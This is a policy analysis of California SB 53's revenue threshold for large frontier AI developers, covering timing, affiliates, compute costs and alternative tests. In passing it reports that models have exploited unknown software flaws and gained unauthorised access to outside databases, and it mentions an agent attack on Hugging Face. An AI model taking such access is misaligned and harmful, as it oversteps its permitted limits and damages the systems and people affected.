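The last row resembles Anthropic in 2024. InterCapital puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at roughly $87 million in January and $1 billion at the end of the year. Dina reports that revenue grew 12-fold to nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, which implies about $380 million in 2024. If SB 53 had been in force in 2025, Anthropic would therefore have been below the threshold all year, even though its annualised revenue was twice the threshold when the year began.

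It crossed the threshold soon after that. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) puts its revenue for the first half of 2025 at $1.16 billion, and Fortune (2026) gives $787 million for the second quarter. That leaves about $373 million for the first quarter, so the running total probably passed $500 million in April. When SB 53 took effect the following January, Anthropic's 2025 revenue immediately put it in the upper tier, provided it was a frontier developer.

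The calendar year also matters for companies whose financial year is different. Suppose a frontier developer's financial year ends on 30 June. Its revenue was $200 million in the second half of 2025, $250 million in the first half of 2026 and $330 million in the second half of 2026. On 1 January 2027, its latest annual accounts show $450 million, but its revenue for calendar year 2026 was $580 million, so it is a large frontier developer. To calculate the calendar-year figure, it has to add half-years from two different sets of accounts.

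### The one-year lag

A developer's tier on any day depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. The table shows two companies that are frontier developers throughout and have no affiliates.

| Year | Growing company: revenue | Its tier | Shrinking company: revenue | Its tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $90 million | Depends on 2025 | $700 million | Depends on 2025 |
| 2027 | $2.4 billion | Lower | $300 million | Upper |
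| 2028 | $5 billion | Upper | $900 million | Lower |
| 2029 | Any amount | Upper | Any amount | Upper |

If the growing company earns its $2.4 billion evenly over the year, it passes $500 million in mid-March 2027 but stays in the lower tier for another nine and a half months. If it releases a frontier model that December, it needs to publish only the seven basic items and does not need a framework.

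The company becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 and must have a framework from that day, because SB 53 has no grace period. The framework must cover its existing frontier models, including the one from December. The company doesn't have to add risk assessments to the December report, because a large frontier developer must publish them when it releases a model or a substantially modified version. If it released a substantially modified version in February, the report for that version would have to include them.

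If the company also failed to report a critical safety incident in November 2027, becoming a large frontier developer later shouldn't expose it to a penalty. The penalty section covers failures by a large frontier developer, and the company wasn't one when the reporting deadline passed. The state might argue that leaving a required document unpublished is a continuing failure that it can penalise from January, but the text doesn't clearly support this.

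The shrinking company must maintain its framework throughout 2027, even as its revenue falls by more than half. On 1 January 2028 it can take the framework down, stop sending summaries of its internal risk assessments to the state, and close its anonymous reporting channel, even though its revenue is about to recover. If a safety engineer used that channel in December 2027, SB 53 doesn't clearly require the company to keep providing monthly updates on the investigation after it changes tier.

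Unlike SB 53, the climate rule covers a company only if its revenue exceeded the threshold in both of the previous two years. Greenberg Traurig attributes the two-year requirement to the large revenue swings that can follow a sale of property or other assets, and FBT Gibbons also mentions restructurings and single years of unusually high revenue. Under the same test, Anthropic would have stayed in the lower tier for all of 2026, because its 2024 revenue was below $500 million. The shrinking company would have left the upper tier at the same time as under SB 53, but its recovery in 2028 wouldn't have brought it back in 2029.

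A company close to the threshold may not know its tier on 1 January, because it needs several weeks to finish the previous year's accounts. Businesses raised this problem under the privacy law, asking when the revenue test applies to a company that is approaching the threshold or has just reached it. The California Attorney General replied only that the question needed further analysis. A developer that expects total revenue between $490 million and $510 million would be prudent to have a framework ready before the year ends.

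### A company bought or sold in mid-year

SB 53 doesn't specify whether "its affiliates" means the developer's current affiliates or those it had during the preceding year. Suppose that on 1 July 2027 a company with steady revenue of $800 million a year buys a frontier developer with revenue of $40 million a year. The developer's tier could change on any of three dates. The same uncertainty arises if the company has owned the developer for years and sells it on that day.

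| Which revenue counts | Laboratory bought on 1 July 2027 moves up on | Laboratory sold on 1 July 2027 moves down on |
|---|---|---|
| All of last year's revenue of today's affiliates | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Only revenue earned while the companies were affiliates | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |
| All of last year's revenue of any company that was an affiliate during that year | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

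The delay after a purchase is longest in the second row. In 2028, the laboratory would count its own $40 million from 2027 but only $400 million from its parent, for the half-year after the purchase. The $440 million total would keep it in the lower tier for another year, even though its group earned $840 million.

The first reading fits the words best. "Its affiliates" most naturally means the companies that are affiliates when someone applies the test, and each of them "had" revenue last year whether or not it was an affiliate then. This reading also suits the purpose of the revenue test, since a laboratory can draw on a new parent's money from the day of the purchase and usually can't draw on a former parent's money after a sale.

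One can reasonably argue for the second reading. Consolidated accounts normally include a new subsidiary's revenue only from the date of purchase, so a company that followed Nelson Mullins' advice and used its consolidated figure might reach this result without thinking about it. The laboratory could also argue that it and its parent didn't "collectively" have any revenue in 2026, because they weren't yet connected. A cautious buyer would prepare a framework before completing the purchase, because under the first reading the laboratory needs one that same day.

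If the laboratory buys a business but not the company that owns it, the seller doesn't become an affiliate, and the business's past revenue still belongs to the seller. Suppose the laboratory buys a chatbot service, including its customers and software, from a company that earned $700 million a year from it. If the purchase takes place on 1 July 2027, the laboratory earns $350 million from the service by the end of the year. Adding its own $40 million brings its 2027 revenue to $390 million, so it stays in the lower tier throughout 2028 unless it has affiliates whose revenue takes the total above $500 million.

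### Checking a private company's revenue

Publicly traded companies must publish their accounts, but most private American companies don't have to. Anthropic's tier in 2026 depended on its 2025 revenue, and the public couldn't see its finances in detail until it filed to sell shares on 26 October. Reuters had reported the 2025 total from a draft about a month earlier. Until then, outsiders relied on leaks and the company's own announcements, such as the annualised revenue rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025 quoted in LatestLY (2026).

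Anthropic's annualised rate of $9 billion was enough to show that it had almost certainly earned more than $500 million that year. An announced rate of $1 billion would have proved little, because the year's total could still have been above or below the threshold. Companies also dispute each other's figures. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* describes an internal memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer accused Anthropic of inflating its annualised revenue through its accounting for cloud sales, and notes that outsiders can see little of private companies' methods.

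SB 53 doesn't require a developer to publish its revenue or declare which tier it is in. An outsider can check whether a company has published a framework, but a missing framework may mean that the company's revenue was $500 million or less, or that it is breaking the law. To work out the revenue of a group of private companies, an outsider would also need to know who controls whom and how much the companies pay one another.

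The state can find out more about a company's revenue than the public can. Companies covered by the climate rule must keep tax records of their revenue for five years and give them to the California Air Resources Board on request. Goodwin identifies the line on the state corporate tax form that shows gross receipts. SB 53 doesn't require developers to keep such records, but the Attorney General can subpoena a developer's accounts during an investigation, if the office has a reason to open one.

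## Does revenue track risk?

Either of two claims could justify a revenue threshold. The first is that the developers that earn the most have the models most likely to cause a catastrophe. The second is that those developers can afford to write and follow a safety framework, while poorer ones may struggle to. Supporters of SB 53 often make both claims in the same sentence, but each needs its own evidence.

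The enacted text in AGORA mostly treats revenue as a measure of a developer's resources. When the California Department of Technology reviews the definitions, section 22757.14 requires it to keep "frontier model" and "frontier developer" aimed at the frontier of AI development, and "large frontier developer" aimed at "well-resourced frontier developers". The instruction for large developers doesn't mention danger, but the duties that depend on revenue, such as assessing catastrophic risk and protecting unreleased weights, are about danger. If revenue measures only a developer's ability to pay for these duties, the legislature knowingly exempted some developers whose models may be just as dangerous, and the justification has to be that the duties would cost them too much.

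### The argument from revenue to danger

Some supporters claim more than that. In a letter quoted in the California Legislature's September analysis, Anthropic says smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". An article in Lawfare says the revenue limit places responsibility on companies with "the most powerful and potentially highest risk systems". The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) is more careful, describing the two thresholds together as a way to cover the largest developers and the riskiest models while sparing smaller companies and less capable systems.

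The reasoning behind these statements seems to have four premises:

- Catastrophic danger comes from what a model can do.
- The most capable models take enormous amounts of computing power to train.
- Companies that can buy that much computing power are rich, or soon will be.
- The law should spare small companies where it safely can.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by what a model does, which supports the premise about capability. Some of the dangers it lists have already appeared on a smaller scale. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) reports that models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

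There is also good evidence that capability depends on compute. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation in 2023, say the two are strongly correlated for a given type of model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls compute the biggest factor in determining which companies can compete at the frontier.

The link from compute to wealth is weaker, because a company can buy computing power with investors' money. It is also the only premise that makes revenue relevant to danger. If every company above 10^26 operations had high revenue, the compute threshold would cover the same companies without a revenue test. Toner and Fist made this point in favour of compute thresholds, arguing that a high threshold automatically exempts smaller developers because the largest models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

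A developer must meet both the compute threshold and the $500 million revenue threshold to enter SB 53's upper tier, so the revenue test can only remove companies from it. Whether revenue is a sound guide to risk depends on how risky those removed companies are. A strong correlation between revenue and risk across the whole economy would be weak evidence for the test, because the compute threshold already excludes nearly all companies.

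### The California Report's caution

Newsom's working group considered tests of this kind before the Legislature adopted one. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), says that "generic developer-level thresholds seem to be generally undesirable" in the current AI landscape. The report gives two reasons. A test of company size may miss important developers, because small companies can build influential and potentially risky models, as DeepSeek had shown. It may also cover huge companies in other industries that are only exploring AI, because it can't separate a company's AI work from the rest of its business.

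The report's general advice is to choose a threshold that matches the aim of the law. Bommasani and colleagues accept that an exemption based on revenue or number of employees may be appropriate if the aim is to encourage startups. To prevent misuse of dangerous abilities, they would classify developers by how their models perform in tests of those abilities. SB 53 has both aims, and it uses revenue to decide who must carry out the duties meant to prevent misuse.

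Examples from other laws show why the aim of a size threshold matters. American businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue can be exempt from federal record-keeping rules on wages and hours, which spares them paperwork. Banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision because regulators consider them important to the whole financial system. A bank's size is part of the danger, since a larger bank leaves larger losses when it fails. An AI developer's revenue isn't part of the danger in the same way, because a model that helps someone make a pathogen could cause the same number of deaths whether its developer earned $40 million or $4 billion that year.

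SB 53 follows the report's advice to use training compute as a first screen, but the Legislature chose revenue for the closer look that should follow. Bommasani and colleagues considered risk evaluations and a model's actual impact the most promising measures for that second step, though they acknowledged that both have practical problems.

### The industry letter

The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and TechNet used the report's caution in the September letter that asked for a focus on "model risk, not developer size". They argued that small companies can develop risky models with abilities similar to large developers' models. They wrote that the bill therefore failed to address "small but malicious models" while imposing significant costs on responsible ones.

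The letter quotes the report's passage on developer size but replaces one sentence with an ellipsis. In that sentence, Bommasani and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may themselves be relatively small by conventional measures such as number of employees. The omission matters because a laboratory with a few hundred employees can earn billions of dollars, which would put it in SB 53's upper tier. The letter's objection applies to SB 53 only where a developer has low revenue.

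It isn't obvious what the trade groups wanted instead. They asked for "a risk-based framework for all frontier models", but the extracts in the committee's analysis don't include a way to measure risk. The simplest way to stop distinguishing by size would be to delete the revenue test, but that would extend the full duties to every developer above 10^26 operations. The groups probably didn't want that, since they complained in the same letter that the reporting schedule was unnecessary and the penalties too steep. Whatever they wanted, their objection has to be tested on actual companies.

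### Large companies that only explore AI

SB 53 doesn't impose duties on established companies in other industries just because their revenue is high. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue, a hundred times the threshold, has no duties under the law if it only fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer customers' questions.

A company with very little AI business can reach the upper tier, but only if it or an affiliate has carried out one of the largest training runs in the world. *SB 53 FAQs*, a supporter's guide from mid-2025, points out that a company could be covered without releasing a model if it started a large enough run and earned its revenue elsewhere. Such a company would have spent roughly $100 million or more on one model, which is hard to describe as merely exploring AI. A model used only internally could also still be dangerous.

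### DeepSeek and the compute threshold

DeepSeek is the only company that both the California Report and the trade groups cite as a small developer with an influential model. But current estimates put its best-known models below the compute threshold, so it is a poor example of the revenue test's flaws.

Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, took 4 × 10^24 operations, or 4% of SB 53's threshold.

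We can make a similar estimate for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model from 2026. Training takes roughly six operations per token (a short piece of text) for each active parameter, or weight. About two of these are used to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active for any one token, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek says it used more than 32 trillion tokens in initial training.

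```
6 × (49 × 10^9 parameters) × (32 × 10^12 tokens) = 9.4 × 10^24 operations
```

This is a little under a tenth of the threshold. It excludes later stages such as reinforcement learning, but those would have to use more than nine times the computing power of the initial training to bring the model to 10^26 operations.

If these estimates are roughly right, DeepSeek isn't a frontier developer for either model, and removing the revenue test would change nothing for it. The example is better evidence against the compute threshold than against the revenue test. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a policy memo from the think tank Third Way, listed DeepSeek V4 among seven frontier models in May 2026, but V4 probably doesn't meet SB 53's definition.

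The trade groups' general point could still be correct. An example would have to be a developer that trained a model using more than 10^26 operations but has low revenue, even when its affiliates' revenue is included. How common such developers are depends on how much that training costs.

### The price of 10^26 operations

The chips in the earlier 58-day run each performed 4 × 10^14 operations per second. At that speed, the cost of 10^26 operations is easy to calculate:

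```
10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14)        = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600        = about 69 million chip-hours
69.4 million × $2 an hour  = about $139 million
```

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, provide more recent assumptions, which they used to estimate the costs of two Chinese developers. Their standard chip is Nvidia's H800, which can theoretically perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at the precision usual in training. They assume that developers achieve between 15 and 35 per cent of this in initial training, and that an hour on one chip costs between $1.50 and $3. Applying those ranges to 10^26 operations gives a wide spread:

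| Assumptions | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier example: 4 × 10^14 operations per second, $2 an hour | 69 million | $139 million |
| H800 at 35 per cent, $1.50 an hour | 80 million | $120 million |
| H800 at 25 per cent, $2 an hour | 112 million | $225 million |
| H800 at 15 per cent, $3 an hour | 187 million | $562 million |
| H800 with lower-precision arithmetic, at 35 per cent, $1.50 an hour | 52 million | $79 million |

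The H100 is similar to the H800 but has more memory and interconnect bandwidth, so a developer with H100s should be nearer the favourable end. The earlier example assumes about 40 per cent of the theoretical speed. Newer chips are faster but cost more to rent. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations per second would need about 28 million hours, costing $111 million at $4 an hour and $167 million at $6.

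*SB 53 FAQs* cites a lower estimate of $70 million for mid-2024. It says experts based such figures on the costs of chips, energy and building data centres, so the figures may be closer to the cost of owning the machines than of renting them. Overall, a little over $100 million is a reasonable estimate for an efficient developer, and an inefficient one could pay several times that.

Besides the final training run, developers pay for experiments, synthetic data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The figures for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly different periods, were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. At those shares, a new laboratory with a $139 million final run would spend about $600 million to $1.4 billion on research and development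 compute in total. This range is rough because it is based on only three companies, and a laboratory that copied methods already known to work might spend less.

These figures partly support the revenue test, because they show that a company with little money can't train a frontier model. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that MiniMax spent only about $32 million on final runs for all the models it released in 2025. At the prices in the earlier example, that would buy less than a quarter of 10^26 operations. But a developer can get the money it needs without any sales.

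### Laboratories with more funding than revenue

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company with about 300 employees, is close to the case critics have in mind. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) reports that the company raised $2 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of more than $20 billion. Its financial adviser put its annual recurring revenue at just over $200 million. That round raised about ten times its annual recurring revenue, enough to cover even the highest estimate of what the compute to develop a model of 10^26 operations would cost.

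Moonshot released Kimi K3 two months later. Whether K3 passes the compute threshold is uncertain, because the company disclosed neither the number of active parameters nor the training data at launch, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. A rough estimate suggests that it doesn't. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports 2.8 trillion parameters in total and says that the model activates 16 of its 896 "experts" (specialised groups of weights) at a time. If nearly all the parameters belong to experts, about 50 billion are active for each token, plus the parts of the model that always run. Even with 100 billion active parameters, Moonshot would have needed about 167 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations in initial training, about five times the 32 trillion that DeepSeek reports for V4. Heavy reinforcement learning could make up some of the difference.

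Other laboratories have raised large sums before earning much. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within months and said it would release no product until it had built a safe superintelligence. Such a laboratory could train a model with more than 10^26 operations, use it for research for years and remain in the lower tier, unless it had an affiliate with high revenue. Public information doesn't clearly show that Moonshot, Safe Superintelligence or any similar company has trained a model that large.

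xAI may have been the nearest real example. *SB 53 FAQs* names it and OpenAI as the only developers publicly known to have trained above 10^26 operations by mid-2025, and to have had revenue above the $100 million threshold in the bill at the time. Even if xAI's own revenue was then still below $500 million, SpaceX's would have put it in the upper tier. The affiliate rule therefore removes some of the most worrying cases, in which a rich owner pays for a laboratory's training. It doesn't help when the money comes from many investors and none of them controls the laboratory.

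The one-year lag keeps even a fast-growing company in the lower tier for a while. Supporters could reply that these exceptions are temporary, since investors expect their money back and a laboratory with an excellent model will soon have customers, as Anthropic did. However, a laboratory that doesn't intend to sell its model may stay in the lower tier much longer.

A model can also be dangerous before its developer sells anything. The OpenAI models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were experimental, and a laboratory with no customers could have run similar agents. A developer may even earn less from a model because it is dangerous. Sexton notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to their latest models in spring 2026 because the models were so effective at cyberattack and defence. Both companies had plenty of other revenue, but a laboratory whose only model was too dangerous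 to sell widely would have little.

### How well revenue predicts capability

Laboratories that spend far more on compute do tend to have more capable models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and the leading American models have generally been more capable than their Chinese competitors. Poorer laboratories can narrow the gap by training on the outputs of stronger models, a method called distillation. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets them match broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Copying published methods also helps, though richer laboratories can copy from poorer ones too.

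Revenue tracks model quality much less closely among the leading developers. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article from July 2026, ranked developers by their best model. It put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Moonshot third, ahead of SpaceX's AI business, Z.ai, Meta, Google DeepMind and Alibaba. Meta, Alibaba and Google's parent, Alphabet, each earn hundreds of times Moonshot's revenue. The ranking is imprecise, since it comes from one newsletter on one date, and Google's entry was a model from its smaller Flash line. Even so, sorting these companies by revenue would have put Moonshot near the bottom.

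How close K3 came to the best models depends on the measure. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, counted results on the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself had published:

| Competing model | Benchmarks on which K3 scored higher |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 of 35 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 of 35 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 12 of 35 |

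Companies tend to choose benchmarks that suit them. The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports early assessments that K3 was level with Opus 4.8 but behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, saw the release as a challenge to the assumption that computing power determines capability. But *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* notes that the model's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. On that evidence, K3 trailed the leading models by about as much as its predecessors had, and it doesn't overturn the link between compute and capability.

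A steady lag still matters for safety, because SB 53 defines catastrophic risk partly by what a model can do, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, and not by how it compares with the best current model. If the trend continues, cheaper models will reach any such capability some time after the leading developers' models do. Revenue may help identify the companies that reach it first, but it is a poor guide to whether a company that reaches it later is safe.

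Large price differences further weaken the link between revenue and risk, because revenue from selling access to a model is the price multiplied by the amount of use. Fortune lists these prices for a million output tokens. The last column shows how many tokens a company would have to sell at each price to earn $500 million from output alone.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens needed to earn $500 million |
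|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable | $50 | 10 trillion |
| Moonshot's K3 | $15 | 33 trillion |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | 114 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 | $0.87 | 575 trillion |

For the same amount of use, DeepSeek would earn less than a fiftieth of what Anthropic does. A low price makes a model available to more people, including people who want to misuse it, and keeps the developer's revenue down. Open-weight models are an extreme case, because people can run them without paying the developer. A model can therefore have far more influence than you would expect from its developer's revenue. Cursor, a coding startup, used a Kimi model to help build its own coding agent, and the American laboratory Thinking Machines used another Kimi model to generate early training data for its Inkling model.

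Low sales can even free up a laboratory's computing power for training. Interconnects points out that Chinese laboratories have much less computing power than American ones but can devote a larger share of it to training, because AI adoption started later in China and fewer customers are using their chips.

### Whether poorer developers could afford the duties

The claim about means is easier to defend, though revenue is an imperfect measure of means too. A laboratory with $2 billion in the bank and $200 million in revenue can pay for a safety team. A company with $600 million in revenue and $700 million in costs may find it harder, but SB 53 puts it in the upper tier.

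SB 53 lets each developer design its own framework, so the cost of compliance varies. Suppose a laboratory hired ten people to write the framework, run the risk assessments and prepare the summaries. Epoch AI puts pay for early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic at roughly $350,000 a year. Ten people at that rate would cost $3.5 million a year, or 2.5 per cent of the cost of a $139 million training run. Senior staff, outside evaluators, extra computing time and delays would add to this. But even at three times the cost, compliance would take up a small part of the budget of any laboratory that had just trained a frontier model.

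Cheaper computing would change this calculation. If 10^26 operations cost $14 million instead of $139 million, the same ten people would cost a quarter as much as the training run, and the exemption would protect companies that might struggle. Cheaper computing would also leave more models outside the upper tier. Sexton cites an Epoch AI projection that 239 models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2030, compared with the handful that had probably done so by mid-2025. Many of them will come from companies already in the upper tier, but some probably won't. The revenue test makes little difference now because few developers are above 10^26 operations with revenue below $500 million. As that group grows, the test will exempt more small companies and miss more of the risk.

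### What the lower tier still provides

Defenders of SB 53 can point out that the revenue test doesn't exempt anyone completely, because the basic duties apply even to a frontier developer with no revenue.

The reply is good where the aim is to learn about harm. If a poorly funded laboratory's model helps someone carry out an attack, the laboratory should tell the state, just as Google would, though SB 53 sets no penalty if it doesn't. The state and the public also learn from a public report on each new model that the laboratory exists and has passed the compute threshold.

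The case for a revenue threshold is less convincing where the aim is prevention. Most incident reports would arrive only after someone had suffered harm. The duties meant to reduce the chance of harm, such as deciding in advance which abilities would be too dangerous and what precautions to take, apply only to the upper tier. The summaries on internal use are also required only of that tier, and they would be the state's main source of information about a laboratory that develops a powerful model but doesn't sell it.

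A smaller developer may still take precautions voluntarily, and one that hopes to sell to large businesses may have to show them some evidence of safety. But Anthropic warned in its letter that, without SB 53, laboratories with increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to cut back their safety programmes to compete. That pressure applies at least as strongly to a laboratory that is short of revenue and trying to catch up.

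### The Legislature's own warning

The Legislature knew that exempting smaller companies might not remain safe, and it acknowledged in finding (n) of the act that their models may one day warrant new legislation.

Toner and Fist's account of the word "frontier" helps to explain this finding. They distinguish models at or beyond the current cutting edge from models above a fixed level of danger. As technology advances, the first group changes, while the second keeps growing and eventually includes models well behind the best. Toner and Fist thought regulation should begin with the cutting edge, where uncertainty about new abilities is greatest. SB 53 takes a similar approach, since finding (k) refers to risks from "the very most advanced" systems. Revenue is a more plausible guide to which companies are at the cutting edge than to which have passed a fixed level of danger. Finding (n) concerns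 companies that may pass that level without ever leading the field.

According to the California Legislature's analysis, the July 2025 version of the bill required the Attorney General to report promptly to the Legislature after determining that less well-resourced developers, or developers well behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk. The report had to include a proposal for managing that risk. The September amendments removed this duty, along with the Attorney General's power to change the definition. The California Department of Technology must now consider recent evidence every year, but it is instructed to keep the upper tier aimed at well-resourced developers and has no express duty to warn the Legislature when poorer ones become dangerous.

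## Other ways to draw the line, and California's review of the definitions

Under section 22757.14, the California Department of Technology (CDT) must recommend every year whether and how to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports that agencies must submit to the Legislature, showed no filing as of August 2026.

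CDT can only recommend updates, which the Legislature must then adopt, as the legal blog Regulatory Oversight points out. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the year after enactment, so if legislators acted on the first report during 2027, a new test would usually apply from January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in each house.

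### What CDT must weigh

The statutory text on the California Department of Technology's website lists five considerations:

- similar thresholds in federal law, regulation or guidance and in international standards for managing catastrophic risk
- input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a person can tell, before starting to train or deploy a model, that the law will apply
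- how complex it is to work out who and what the law covers
- whether parties other than the developer can verify the answer

CDT must take all five into account, but the one about federal law is stronger, because CDT "shall align" with any definition of these terms in a federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. So far CDT has had little to align with. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 operations as a reporting threshold, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2026, Newsom still complained of "inaction by Congress" in the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

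The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The resulting duties apply regardless of the developer's revenue. The California Department of Technology must consider that threshold but doesn't have to adopt it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be a difficult case even under the European threshold, because its estimated initial training falls just short of it and a little reinforcement learning would take it over.

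The instruction to keep the upper tier aimed at "well-resourced" developers also limits what CDT can recommend. CDT could propose measuring resources by spending or capital instead of revenue. A test of what a developer's models can do would suit that tier poorly, because a developer with little money can have a dangerous model. Such a test would be easier to add to the definition of a frontier model or a frontier developer.

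CDT collected comments through an online form with a separate field for each definition, and may publish the responses with respondents' names. Comments closed on 1 June, before the July attack on Hugging Face and the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. CDT can still consider both, because the statute separately requires it to assess recent evidence and developments.

California's review could find reasons to narrow or widen the law's coverage. Orrick presents the review as a safeguard against "scope creep", since cheaper computing and continued investment will take more models past the compute threshold. Finding (n) of the act, by contrast, points towards new rules for smaller companies whose models become dangerous.

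In April 2025, before SB 53 had any of these definitions, the Institute for Law & AI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* described three obstacles to keeping legal definitions current. Companies fear sudden changes that upset their plans, critics fear that agencies with broad discretion will extend the law too far, and the agencies may lack the necessary expertise. The comments recommended predictable periodic reviews as part of the answer. SB 53 requires periodic reviews, and it removes the fear of overreach by giving CDT no power to change the definitions. As a result, even an urgent correction must go through the whole legislative process. The act addresses expertise only by requiring CDT to consult people who may have it.

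### A laboratory with money but few customers

To compare the alternatives, suppose a laboratory in California has raised $3 billion from investors, none of whom controls it. In 2026 it earned $20 million and trained a foundation model using 2 × 10^26 operations. At the price in the earlier example, the final training run would have cost about $280 million. The laboratory spent $900 million on AI research and development (R&D) that year, including $700 million on computing, and plans to spend $1.2 billion on R&D in 2027.

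On 1 January 2027 this company is a smaller frontier developer, and its revenue would have to grow more than 25-fold to put it in the upper tier. Yet the ten-person safety team in the earlier example would cost only about 0.4 per cent of what the company spent on R&D in 2026. Lack of money shouldn't excuse it from writing a safety framework.

### Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that frontier AI laws should regulate large developers as companies, and that whether a company is covered should depend on a property of the company itself. Ball had been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. The Carnegie Endowment published their paper on 7 July 2025, the day before Wiener added the transparency rules to SB 53.

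Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI R&D in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. It defines advanced AI R&D as work aimed at building models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of typical human cognition. They offer the text as an illustration and say that legislators could choose another amount or count only spending on compute.

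The laboratory's $900 million in 2026 is below the threshold, but its plan for 2027 would bring it under the law on 1 January. SB 53's revenue test does not take future plans into account, although its definition of a frontier developer does, with the words "intends to use".

Most of the paper is an argument against using training compute to draw the line. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, improved largely through reinforcement learning and the use of more computing power on each answer. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models in mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used too little training compute to be covered by SB 1047. A developer can also run dozens or hundreds of small models together, and the group is not necessarily safer than one large model.

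They add that training compute is hard to count. It is unclear whether the total should include the computing power used to produce synthetic training data or to repeat part of a run that failed, and whether training ever ends if a model keeps learning after release. A developer might also use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a second model that stays below the threshold. It is unclear whether the law should treat the second model as though it were above. States could answer these questions differently, and developers could arrange their training to benefit from the answers each state chose.

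Another argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer may let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or quietly drop an internal safeguard. A capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens could become dangerous when combined with a weaker model that knows about them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this to banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. Medicines, by contrast, seldom become riskier after they leave the factory, so it is reasonable to approve them one at a time.

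SB 53 already reflects part of this argument. It uses a model's compute to identify the developer, but some of its duties, such as those on internal governance and whistleblowers, concern how the company behaves. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such hybrids as a sensible intermediate step. They also mention a trigger that combines a model above 10^26 operations with minimum annual spending, which is SB 53's structure with spending in place of revenue.

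Most of their reasons for a company-level test would support revenue as well as spending. Both change more slowly than the technology, generalist legislators can understand both, and a high threshold on either spares startups. Spending works better for a laboratory with investors but few customers, because the laboratory spends the money before the model exists and any sales come later. A spending test also addresses the objection in the California Report that company size can't separate AI from the rest of a business, since a supermarket chain with a small AI team spends little on AI research.

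### Objections to a spending test

A developer might split its R&D spending among several companies so that none exceeds the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have handled similar tactics in corporate, bankruptcy, labour and banking law, and that with so few companies at the frontier, an evasion would be obvious. Their reply is persuasive for companies under common control, and SB 53's affiliate rule would cover most such cases if the Legislature applied it to spending.

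Ordinary accounting seems a bigger problem than bad faith. Suppose a laboratory buys $1.5 billion of chips and expects them to last five years. It has paid the full amount, but its accounts would normally spread the cost at about $300 million a year. Whether the laboratory "has spent" more than $1 billion depends on which figure the law uses. This ambiguity doesn't arise for a laboratory that rents the same chips. A laboratory that gets free computing time from a partner may have spent nothing on it, though the research is the same. A statute could settle these points, but it would need several more sentences than Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text.

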